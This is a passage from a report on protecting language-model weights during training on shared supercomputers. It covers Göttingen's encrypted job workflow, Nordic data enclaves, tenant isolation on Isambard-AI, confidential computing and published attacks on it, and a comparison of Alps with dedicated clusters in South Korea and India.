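An earlier Commission package, published in November 2025, would create a single framework for reporting incidents, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Targeted Amendments to NIS2 to Simplify Compliance*. At Fugaku, RIKEN informed the ministry on 13 November and the privacy regulator on the 16th. A single report could have reached both on the first evening, but it would not by itself have warned users any sooner.

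## Göttingen's secure partition and confidential computing

A file system shared by every project is rarely acceptable for patients' records, so some centres have built protected areas whose data should be unreadable even to an intruder with root access elsewhere on the machine. None of the areas described here is known to have been used to train a large language model, and most have far too few GPUs for it. The method used by GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, comes closest to supporting such training because it turns ordinary compute nodes into protected ones by changing only their software.

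### How a protected job runs in Göttingen

*Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker already has root on the login nodes and ordinary compute nodes. Anything that passes through those nodes must therefore be unreadable before it gets there.

The user's own computer packs the data into one encrypted container and the software into another. It also encrypts the job script so that only the protected nodes can read it, and the user signs the script with a private key. The user then uploads the containers and script to the shared file system and sends the container keys to a key server outside the cluster.

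Slurm treats the job like any other and assigns it a protected node. The node checks the signature, then decrypts the script, which contains a token for the key server. The token works only once, so if a thief uses it first, the real job fails and the user learns of the theft. The node exchanges the token for the keys, opens the containers and runs the program, which can write its results only to another encrypted container. The user downloads that container and decrypts it locally.

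Protected nodes start from a hardened master copy of the operating system that a central server provides. They accept no SSH logins and almost no other connections. The fast network carries their data unencrypted, so its switches drop any packet sent between a protected node and an ordinary one. Software on a node cannot change this rule. Both kinds of node still have to reach the storage servers, so someone who took over a storage server could try to attack the protected nodes from there.

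Nolte and colleagues consider the unencrypted traffic a fairly low risk even without this separation, because a spy could hardly use the numbers that nodes exchange. This may be true of a simulation, but in many training runs the nodes send each other pieces of the weights, so the separation is essential for a language model.

### Whom the team still has to trust

The design depends on the security of two computers: the user's own and the image server.

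| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Root on a login node or an ordinary compute node | Encrypted containers and scripts |
| A user's account in Slurm, but not the signing key | Nothing, because the node rejects the unsigned job |
| A stolen key-server token | Nothing, because the server sends keys only to protected nodes |
| The image server | Potentially everything on the protected nodes |
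| The user's computer | Everything that the user can open |

The 2020 intruders, who had root on login nodes, could not have read a checkpoint protected in this way, though they could have deleted or damaged it. At Fugaku, this protection would have worked unless the stolen administrator key opened the image server. GWDG keeps its image server in a stricter zone than its other management servers and blocks connections from them.

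In March 2026, *HPC bei der GWDG in Göttingen* (Krey, 2026) still listed Secure Boot as a next step for GWDG. Secure Boot makes a computer check the signature on its operating system before starting it. Without this check, a protected node starts whatever image it receives over the network.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that someone with root access cannot impersonate a user, because the signing key never reaches the cluster. However, GWDG's *Getting Started* tells users to get the private signing key from the administrator, who also gives them their token for the key server. An administrator who kept copies of both might be able to submit a job in the user's name and open the user's data. Users could avoid this by creating the signing key themselves and giving GWDG only the public key.

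### The measured slowdown

Nolte and colleagues tested the workflow by using an existing neural network to classify the stages of sleep in 100 recordings, each from one night. The test did not involve training a model. They also measured how fast the nodes could read and write encrypted files.

| Measurement | Ordinary | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per recording | 213.5 s | 220 s |
| Fixed extra time per job | None | 6.63 s |
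| Large writes from one node | 2.8 GiB/s | 0.6 GiB/s |
| Large writes from 80 nodes | 9.2 GiB/s | 6.0 GiB/s |
| Large reads by 80 nodes | 8.7 GiB/s | 3.2 GiB/s |

The sleep analysis took about 3% longer, and a few extra seconds per job hardly matter when a job runs all day. Writing checkpoints is a bigger problem. At the single-node speeds, saving the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 25 minutes instead of about five and a half. Only one node at a time can write to such a container, so a large run would need a different method. The 80-node test used software that encrypts each file separately. At that speed, the same checkpoint would take about two and a half minutes, less than a minute longer than without encryption, which a team that saves one every hour could accept.

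The lack of interactive access would probably bother developers more. GWDG's *Use Cases & Requirements* recommends the service for long jobs that need no human intervention. In the published design, the nodes allow no logins and the usual monitoring is off. If Tilde had trained its model in Göttingen, its team would have seen the jumps in training error only after a job had ended and the team had downloaded the output. Shorter jobs would help, but each one needs new tokens and another wait in the queue.

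GWDG takes part in KISSKI, an AI service centre for critical infrastructure. KISSKI offers researchers, public bodies and companies a hardened *Secure HPC Partition* with Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, but does not publish its size. According to Krey's figures, the whole GPU cluster has 420 A100s and 100 H100s, which several groups of users share. Training a model the size of TildeOpen would take a large part of the cluster for weeks or months.

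GWDG can enlarge the protected section without buying hardware, because a script changes the nodes' settings and restarts them from the protected section's image. A larger centre such as CSC could in principle do the same for a single training run. Training TildeOpen used 192 nodes, about 6% of LUMI's GPU nodes. To protect that many, CSC would first have to build a trusted image server, a trusted key server and trusted network separation.

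### Enclaves in Finland, Sweden and Norway

LUMI currently has nothing comparable. *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services* (2026), a guide from Kielipankki, the Language Bank of Finland, states that neither the project files nor the traffic between compute nodes is encrypted, so an intruder with root access could read every project's data. The guide therefore describes CSC's supercomputers as unsuitable for medical records and state secrets.

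CSC has a separate service for sensitive data, SD Desktop, where each project works on virtual computers without an internet connection. Sweden's equivalent is Bianca, which Uppsala University's computing centre, UPPMAX, divides into one virtual cluster per project.

| | SD Desktop | Bianca |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Project members, through a browser and multi-factor login | Project members with two-factor login, from a Swedish university network or VPN |
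| How data leaves | Only the project manager can export it | Through the "wharf", a file area visible from the internet; UPPMAX logs transfers |
| Staff who could read the data | In theory, administrators with very high privileges | Apparently, system administrators |
| GPUs | One L40S with 48 GB per GPU desktop, on request | 20 A100s with 40 GB each, for all projects |
| Source | CSC, Kielipankki | UPPMAX |

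According to CSC's *Create virtual desktop and volume*, a project can have at most six desktops. Even if CSC approved a GPU for each, the six GPUs would be in separate virtual computers, and TildeOpen's 60 GB of weights would not fit on a single GPU unless they were rounded to lower precision. Bianca's A100 GPUs could together hold the model, but 20 of them would need about eight and a half years for TildeOpen's main run if each did as much work per hour as one of LUMI's modules. Each Bianca node also has only two 10-gigabit network connections, which would slow training further.

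CSC used to let users get around this limit by sending jobs from the enclave to the Puhti supercomputer, where it reserved a full node for each job and returned the results encrypted. Puhti no longer runs jobs, according to CSC's *Virtual machine flavors and Billing Unit rates*. CSC is working on encrypted processing on its new national machine, Roihu, with easier transfers from SD Desktop, and plans to extend the transfers to LUMI later. That would be more useful to model developers than a few extra GPUs inside the enclave.

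These enclaves were also designed for sensitive data, which Kielipankki's guide defines as data whose leak would not be catastrophic and contrasts with company secrets. A start-up's unreleased weights would be a company secret, so the start-up should ask CSC whether the enclave is suitable before uploading them.

Norway's TSD, developed by the University of Oslo, also offers high-performance computing for sensitive data. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (2021) describes a Dutch alternative, in which the national centre SURF built private virtual clusters on a shared machine. Nolte and colleagues object that this approach needs its own Lustre file system and that it is unclear what protects a virtual cluster if someone takes over the computer it runs on. Their design avoids this problem by giving the protected job the whole node.

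### Separating tenants on Isambard-AI

In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe separating tenants on Isambard-AI, a far more powerful machine. They took some of its nodes out of Slurm and ran Kubernetes on them, a program common in commercial clouds that starts and supervises containers on many computers.

The usual network rules do not cover Isambard-AI's fast network, because traffic there bypasses the operating system's kernel. Watson and colleagues therefore gave each job a number that identifies its section of the network, and the switches deliver data only within a section. Modified network software decides which number a container may use based on the container's network identity, which programs inside the container cannot change.

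Watson and colleagues tried the system on two uses. One was FRIDGE, which lets a hospital or university with its own enclave send jobs to Isambard-AI. The jobs run in an isolated cluster without a direct public connection, while the home institution keeps control of access and data. The other was a service for users, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, who want to run a model in isolation for a long time. To test this service, they ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on eight GPUs in two nodes.

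The isolation worked in tests. Two containers with the same number could communicate, but not after one number was changed. A third container given a victim's identifiers still could not listen in. Small messages took 3.11 microseconds instead of 2.22, but the added delay came from Kubernetes, not the isolation. Large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second.

The system's own builders ran these preliminary tests and found a serious weakness. Jobs that use the fast network currently run with broad permissions on the node, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge undermines the isolation. A malicious job might use those permissions to take over the node and reach its other tenants. One component had also gone more than a year without activity from its developers.

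Watson and colleagues did not test a training run. They expect Slurm to keep handling the largest jobs, and suggest fine-tuning as a later use. Encrypted files are stored on the nodes' own disks, so there is no shared storage yet for a large run's checkpoints. The network separation is the most promising part for model developers, because LUMI and Alps use the same type of network.

### How confidential computing would help

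In Göttingen and on Isambard-AI, the weights are still readable in the memory of the node using them. Confidential computing aims to protect them there too, and it has three parts.

First, the processor runs the job in a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key the operator cannot read. The processor and the GPU then agree on another key and encrypt everything that passes between them, while the GPU blocks other access to its memory. Finally, both chips produce an attestation, a signed report of the firmware and software they started. The manufacturer builds the signing keys into the chips.

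Attestation would address the main weakness of Göttingen's secure partition. The team's key server could require an attestation report from each node before releasing any keys. If someone had altered the system image, the report would not match the expected one, and the server would withhold the keys. With attestation, the team would depend much less on the centre's administrators but more on Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

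The slowdown from confidential computing depends on how many GPUs the job uses. On a single GPU it should be modest, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory and mainly the training text has to cross the encrypted link. With several GPUs, the chips must also encrypt the corrections they exchange at every step. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that training steps on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average, and over 41 times as long in the worst case. With an eightfold slowdown, TildeOpen's main run would have needed 12 million GPU-hours. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the direct links between GPUs in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown considerably.

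Figures for hundreds of nodes are harder to find. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that earlier surveys largely neglected the trade-off between security and speed. The review itself focuses on running trained models in commercial clouds.

Few of the machines used for national models appear able to provide the full protection:

- LUMI's MI250X GPUs have no confidential mode.
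- Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia's GH200, whose processor half appears to lack the encrypted environment.
- MareNostrum 5 has H100s and ABCI has H200s. Both types support confidential computing, but the nodes also need suitable processors, and the centre has to turn the feature on.
- In Göttingen, the H100s support it and the more numerous A100s do not.

### Attacks on confidential computing

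Researchers have repeatedly broken parts of this protection. In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from systems protected by Intel and AMD. They could then forge attestations, including ones that made an unprotected Nvidia GPU job look protected. A team relying on such an attestation would have sent its keys to a machine the attacker could read.

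TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so the remote intruders of 2020 and 2026 could not have used it. Employees and maintenance contractors may have that access, and they are among the people confidential computing is meant to exclude. StackWarp, which researchers at the German centre CISPA disclosed in January 2026, needs no physical access. Until the operator installed AMD's fix, it let someone who controlled the host computer interfere with programs inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology.

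Confidential computing would still make theft much harder for an intruder who has only an ordinary root exploit. A centre should use it in addition to locked rooms, updates and separate networks.

### The team's own accounts and the export of the weights

If a team combined Göttingen's workflow with confidential computing and attackers could break neither, the easiest target would probably be a developer's laptop. In Göttingen's design, the data starts out unencrypted on the laptop, which also stores the signing key and the tokens and receives the results. GWDG warns its users to guard this computer with the utmost care. A team with valuable weights should use a separate computer for this work, with no e-mail, web browsing or experimental packages.

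A malicious package like the fake torchtriton could still read the weights on the protected node if a developer unknowingly included it in the encrypted container. It would have trouble sending them out, because the node blocks outside connections and the program can write only to the encrypted output, but it could alter the model. Attestation would not reveal the tampering if the team had approved the infected container, nor would it reveal poisoned training text.

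Trained weights eventually have to leave the enclave. Enclaves for medical research are designed mostly to export small results, such as tables and averages. In GöTRE, Göttingen's enclave, staff check each export by hand, mainly to make sure nobody can identify a patient. They could not usefully read 60 GB of weights. Finland has relaxed a similar check. According to CSC's *Data management*, researchers who use health registers have assessed the risk of most exports themselves since May 2026, although the data authority can still ask to see the results.

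A model needs a different kind of check. The final training job can record a hash of the weights, and the centre can release only a file that matches it, to a destination agreed in advance. SD Desktop allows only the project manager to export, which stops an ordinary member from leaving with the model but makes the manager's account a more attractive target for theft. Requiring a second person to approve the export would remove that weakness. This would take little time, because a team exports its final weights only once or a few times and can test earlier checkpoints inside the enclave if the centre provides enough GPUs there.

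## Apertus on Alps compared with models trained on dedicated clusters

South Korea gives each team in its national model contest about 1,000 GPUs. Switzerland trained its national model, Apertus, on Alps, a machine it shares with weather forecasters, chemists and astrophysicists. A dedicated cluster keeps out other researchers and anyone who steals their accounts. The 2020 intruders used stolen accounts to move between centres. A dedicated cluster offers much less protection against administrators, suppliers and malicious packages, and it puts valuable weights in one well-known place.

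### The Apertus run

ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with CSCS and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the model's technical report, *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Training the larger model took 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs at a time and about six million GPU-hours, four times as many as TildeOpen. That figure leaves out failures, downtime and slow early runs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with overheads, such a run takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

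Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a node, so the run used 38% of them at its largest. CSCS staff describe the run from the operator's side in Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. Pre-training, the long first stage, lasted from March to early August 2025. The number of nodes varied, as CSCS added some to meet the release deadline and guaranteed only a minimum of progress when other urgent work filled most of the machine.

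The developers published the weights, training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year (Ibrahim, 2026, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*), and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website now lists version 1.5, also with open weights. Tampering was therefore a bigger danger than theft, as with TildeOpen. The jobs saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 24 minutes at the speed of CSCS's tests on 4,096 GPUs. At that rate, a team has to automate the hashing of its checkpoints.

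### What Alps's virtual clusters separate

CSCS divides Alps into virtual clusters, which are groups of nodes with their own settings, services and software. Apertus was trained on Clariden, a virtual cluster of about 1,500 nodes for the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model. Weather forecasting and traditional simulations have their own virtual clusters. The boundaries exist only in software, so staff can move a node to another virtual cluster by changing its label and reconfiguring it.

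This gave Apertus more separation than an ordinary queue, since chemists' jobs, for example, normally ran on other nodes. But other AI researchers also used Clariden, and they would recognize a checkpoint's value. Outsiders can also get time there. Raffi and colleagues, most of whom work at Italian universities, reserved 1,320 of its GPUs for speed tests.

The virtual clusters also shared storage. Unrelated jobs slowed the training by using the same file system, and the Apertus team made the file system less available to everyone else when it converted its text into tokens. To improve speed, CSCS eventually moved the 63 terabytes of training text to flash storage and directed the checkpoints to a large disk system, which handles long, continuous writes well. If an intruder had gained root on a node in another virtual cluster that used the same disks, the node's label alone would not have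 protected the checkpoints. Lustre's node maps could have protected them, and CSCS may well use them.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues count it as an advantage that CSCS could install critical updates on other virtual clusters while postponing them on the nodes training Apertus. Postponing updates avoided interruptions, but it would be dangerous if an update fixed a kernel flaw like Copy Fail. Coles and colleagues report that the newest kernel validated for Alps still contained a bug that Linux developers had fixed in 2022. The bug crashed nodes and, as far as they report, was not a security problem, but a security fix could be just as late.

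### Dedicated clusters in South Korea and elsewhere

South Korea launched its national AI model project in June 2025 with five teams, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the current stage (한, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*). The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, although it is also planning a separate project for a more powerful model (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

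The models trained on dedicated clusters are much larger than Apertus. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. Its weights take up almost 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits each, but a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could still copy them in about 18 minutes.

It is less clear who operates the hardware. NHN Cloud, a commercial company, runs 7,656 government GPUs in a Seoul data centre, according to 강 (2026), in *정부 GPU 7656장 운영 최전선…'NHN 팩토리X' 가보니*, but no one has publicly confirmed that the three teams train there. SK Telecom rents out GPUs as well as leading a team, so its rivals have good reason to ask whose staff have root access to their nodes. The science ministry's August briefing covered scores and costs but not security, judging by the questions and answers in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU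 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Without published terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a team has its own network and storage or only its own GPUs. CINECA does publish its terms, although they promise users little.

India also relies on private operators. In April 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months through the IndiaAI Mission, a subsidised scheme. Apertus used the same number of GPUs at its peak. The companies that supply the scheme can also serve other customers, so a "dedicated" cluster may be a reserved part of a commercial data centre.

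Europe's AI gigafactories were still plans in late 2026, so they were not yet an alternative. The European Commission presented them in 2025 as sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, built with private partners. They would probably serve many customers at once, making them more like a large commercial cloud than one team's private cluster.

### The threats compared

| Threat | Shared machine such as Alps | Dedicated cluster |
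|---|---|---|
| Other users | Many, separated mostly by software | Removed if nobody else uses the nodes, network or storage |
| Stolen academic accounts | A key stolen at another centre may work | Mostly removed, unless university partners log in |
| Administrators | Can usually reach every project | Remain, and work for the operator |
| Vendors | Help with drivers, network and repairs | Remain |
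| Public web services | Portals, status pages, model services | Remain if the operator connects any to the cluster |
| Software the team installs | Runs with the user's permissions | Remains |
| Physical access | Centre staff and contractors | Remains, at a site with more to steal |

The differences in the first two rows are the main reason to pay for a dedicated cluster. If only a few dozen employees can log in, the operator can give each one a hardware key and notice an unfamiliar login quickly. The advantage shrinks as the team grows. SK Telecom credits its results to a consortium of companies and institutions, and any of their staff who work on the training will need accounts.

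Separate machines also limit how much one project's mistakes affect others. During the Apertus project, someone ran a large web crawl from CSCS, partly to check which sites had opted out of AI training. Internet providers raised alarms because the traffic resembled an attack meant to overwhelm their networks. If they had blocked CSCS's addresses, unrelated projects there would have lost access to outside services.

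At CSCS, the engineers responsible for machine learning could change the nodes' system settings without going through system engineering. This speeds up repairs but increases the number of people a developer has to trust. Dedicated clusters also need administrators, and a stolen administrator key for one would give access to fewer projects than the key taken at Fugaku, but it would still give access to the valuable model.

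Vendor involvement is just as hard to avoid on a dedicated cluster. Nvidia and HPE engineers helped fix drivers and network software for Apertus, and four of them co-wrote CSCS's account. A company with a newer cluster and fewer specialists would probably need more of this help.

A team also brings its software habits to a dedicated cluster. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model improves by having its answers scored, the Apertus team often needed patches that the software's developers had not yet released. A package mirror that holds back new releases for a week would have stopped this work. Malware on a dedicated cluster would have access to fewer files belonging to other users, but it could still read the team's checkpoints.

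Public web services are a growing risk on Alps. CSCS's infrastructure hosted a web application in which volunteers labelled training examples directly on the stored datasets. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer CSCS service that gives people access over the internet to models running on Alps nodes. A bad combination of settings behind such a service could open a path like the one at Fugaku. Companies face the same problem when they launch a product. Upstage, for example, plans to offer its model through the web portal Daum. But a company can at least run the public service and the training on separate machines.

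Korean reporters toured NHN's data hall in August 2026 and published its district, floor and number of GPUs. Alps's location in Lugano is also public. But most of what a bribed technician could take from Alps is research that will appear in journals anyway, whereas a cluster built for a few national models holds little besides those models. An intruder who breaks in over the network also has less to search through on a dedicated cluster, though on Alps a search for very large files would probably find a model soon.

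### Prices and idle time

The Korean ministry puts six months' rental of one team's GPUs at about 40 billion won. That is roughly $30 million at the exchange rate used in The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), or $6.80 per GPU-hour if the GPUs run continuously. Each idle day wastes about $160,000. The Granted database values EuroHPC time at $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, Apertus's six million GPU-hours would have cost $18 million, or about $26.5 million with overheads. The hourly prices are not directly comparable, because a B200 does considerably more work per hour than a GH200.

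For its separate project, South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). That is about $290,000 per GPU, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs. Over four years, each GPU would cost $8.30 per hour of use if it were always busy and $16.50 if it were idle half the time.

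One national model may not keep a dedicated cluster busy. A run like Apertus needs 4,096 GPUs for about a quarter of a year, and smaller experiments would fill only part of the other nine months. The owner could rent out the spare time, but the cluster would then be shared with other users. Alps, by contrast, has been full from the start, according to its director, Thomas Schulthess, in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026).

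### How much concurrent jobs slow each other

Sharing a machine also slows jobs down, because they compete for the network. Raffi and colleagues measured this with a program that sends the same kinds of messages as a real training job but replaces the calculations with pauses. They ran several such jobs at once on each machine.

| Machine | Simulated job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 70-billion-parameter model on 224 GPUs | About 15% on average, or 5% with nodes grouped four to a network switch |
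| Leonardo | Mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 GPUs, ordinary queue | 65% on average in the worst case |
| Alps | Mixture-of-experts model on 512 GPUs, ordinary queue | 10% or more in a few runs |
| LUMI | Large models split across GPUs in several ways | None of significance |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts, which are on different GPUs, so network traffic is especially heavy. On Leonardo, the slowdown appeared only when Slurm spread the job across more than three sections of the network. Apertus divided its work in the same general way as the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, and training arranged this way hardly slowed down on Alps.

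The slowdown would probably be smaller in real training than in the simulation. In one comparison on a LUMI node, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the simulated one, so real training would spend a smaller share of its time waiting for the network. A 15% slowdown would have added 900,000 GPU-hours to Apertus's main run, worth $2.7 million at $3 an hour, which is much less than the cost of leaving 4,096 GPUs idle for most of a year.

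These tests did not cover storage, which caused Apertus more trouble. Training speed varied widely and jobs often had to restart before storage moved to flash and an Nvidia driver fault was fixed.

### Reserved nodes, separate storage and a private partition

A team on a public machine can get some of the benefits of a dedicated cluster by reserving whole nodes for the entire run. This keeps other users' jobs off those nodes, but it doesn't protect checkpoints stored on a shared disk. It also usually makes the training speed steadier, though on JUPITER some jobs ran more slowly in the reserved section than in the ordinary queue. When training stops, the reserved nodes sit idle, and an hour's pause on 4,096 GPUs costs the centre about $12,000 in computing time.

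A separate file system, attached only to the team's nodes, would protect the checkpoints from an intruder with root elsewhere on the machine. It need not be large, because Apertus's training text and 50 checkpoints of about a terabyte each would take up about 113 terabytes, or about 2% of Alps's five-petabyte flash system. To stay within that size, the team would have to delete older checkpoints or copy them elsewhere. CSCS already moved the training text for speed, so separating the checkpoints for security seems a small further step.

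The most complete of these options is a temporary private partition with its own nodes, storage and login node, and no direct internet connection. Alps's virtual clusters already provide much of what this requires, because staff can regroup nodes for one project and return them afterwards, although they start each move by hand. The partition would still depend on the management system that assigns the labels and starts the nodes, just as Göttingen's secure partition depends on its image server. The centre would also have to separate the network traffic. According to Conciatore and colleagues, CSCS is developing environments with no outside connection for sensitive data, and these might suit an unreleased model if they become large enough.

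A private partition looks like the best value for a model whose weights must stay secret for a few months. Other researchers use its nodes afterwards, so they don't sit idle for the other nine months of the year. A company that expects to train secret models continuously has more reason to have its own cluster.

### Openness and skills

Supporters of public machines argue that training a model on them leaves skills and software that others can use. Coles and colleagues list several examples from Apertus. Their engineers rewrote one of the model's calculations to run about 20% faster. They worked with vendors to trace a network slowdown to a fault in libfabric, an open-source communications library, and the fix is now available to all its users. They also fixed a program that picked network port numbers at random. Two copies on the same node rarely picked the same number in small tests, but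 on 256 nodes the chance of at least one clash rose to about 78%.

Private operators can build the same skills, and some publish their repairs, but they have less reason to explain what went wrong. CSCS's account also has a practical use for security, because other centres can read that validated kernels lagged behind and that a user's crawl nearly got the whole site blocked, and then check their own machines.

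Independence is a weaker argument than it may appear, because Alps runs on American chips and an American company's network. Schulthess accepts that Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. South Korea's Nvidia clusters also depend on American technology.

Conciatore and colleagues give a different argument for public machines. If a centre supports only pre-training, researchers may have to move the model to a commercial cloud to adapt it, which gives another operator a copy of the weights. Keeping all the work at CSCS would avoid this. But CSCS has so far set aside only about a dozen of Alps's more than 2,500 nodes for services beyond pre-training. The internet-facing parts of those services also need to be kept well separated from any unreleased model.
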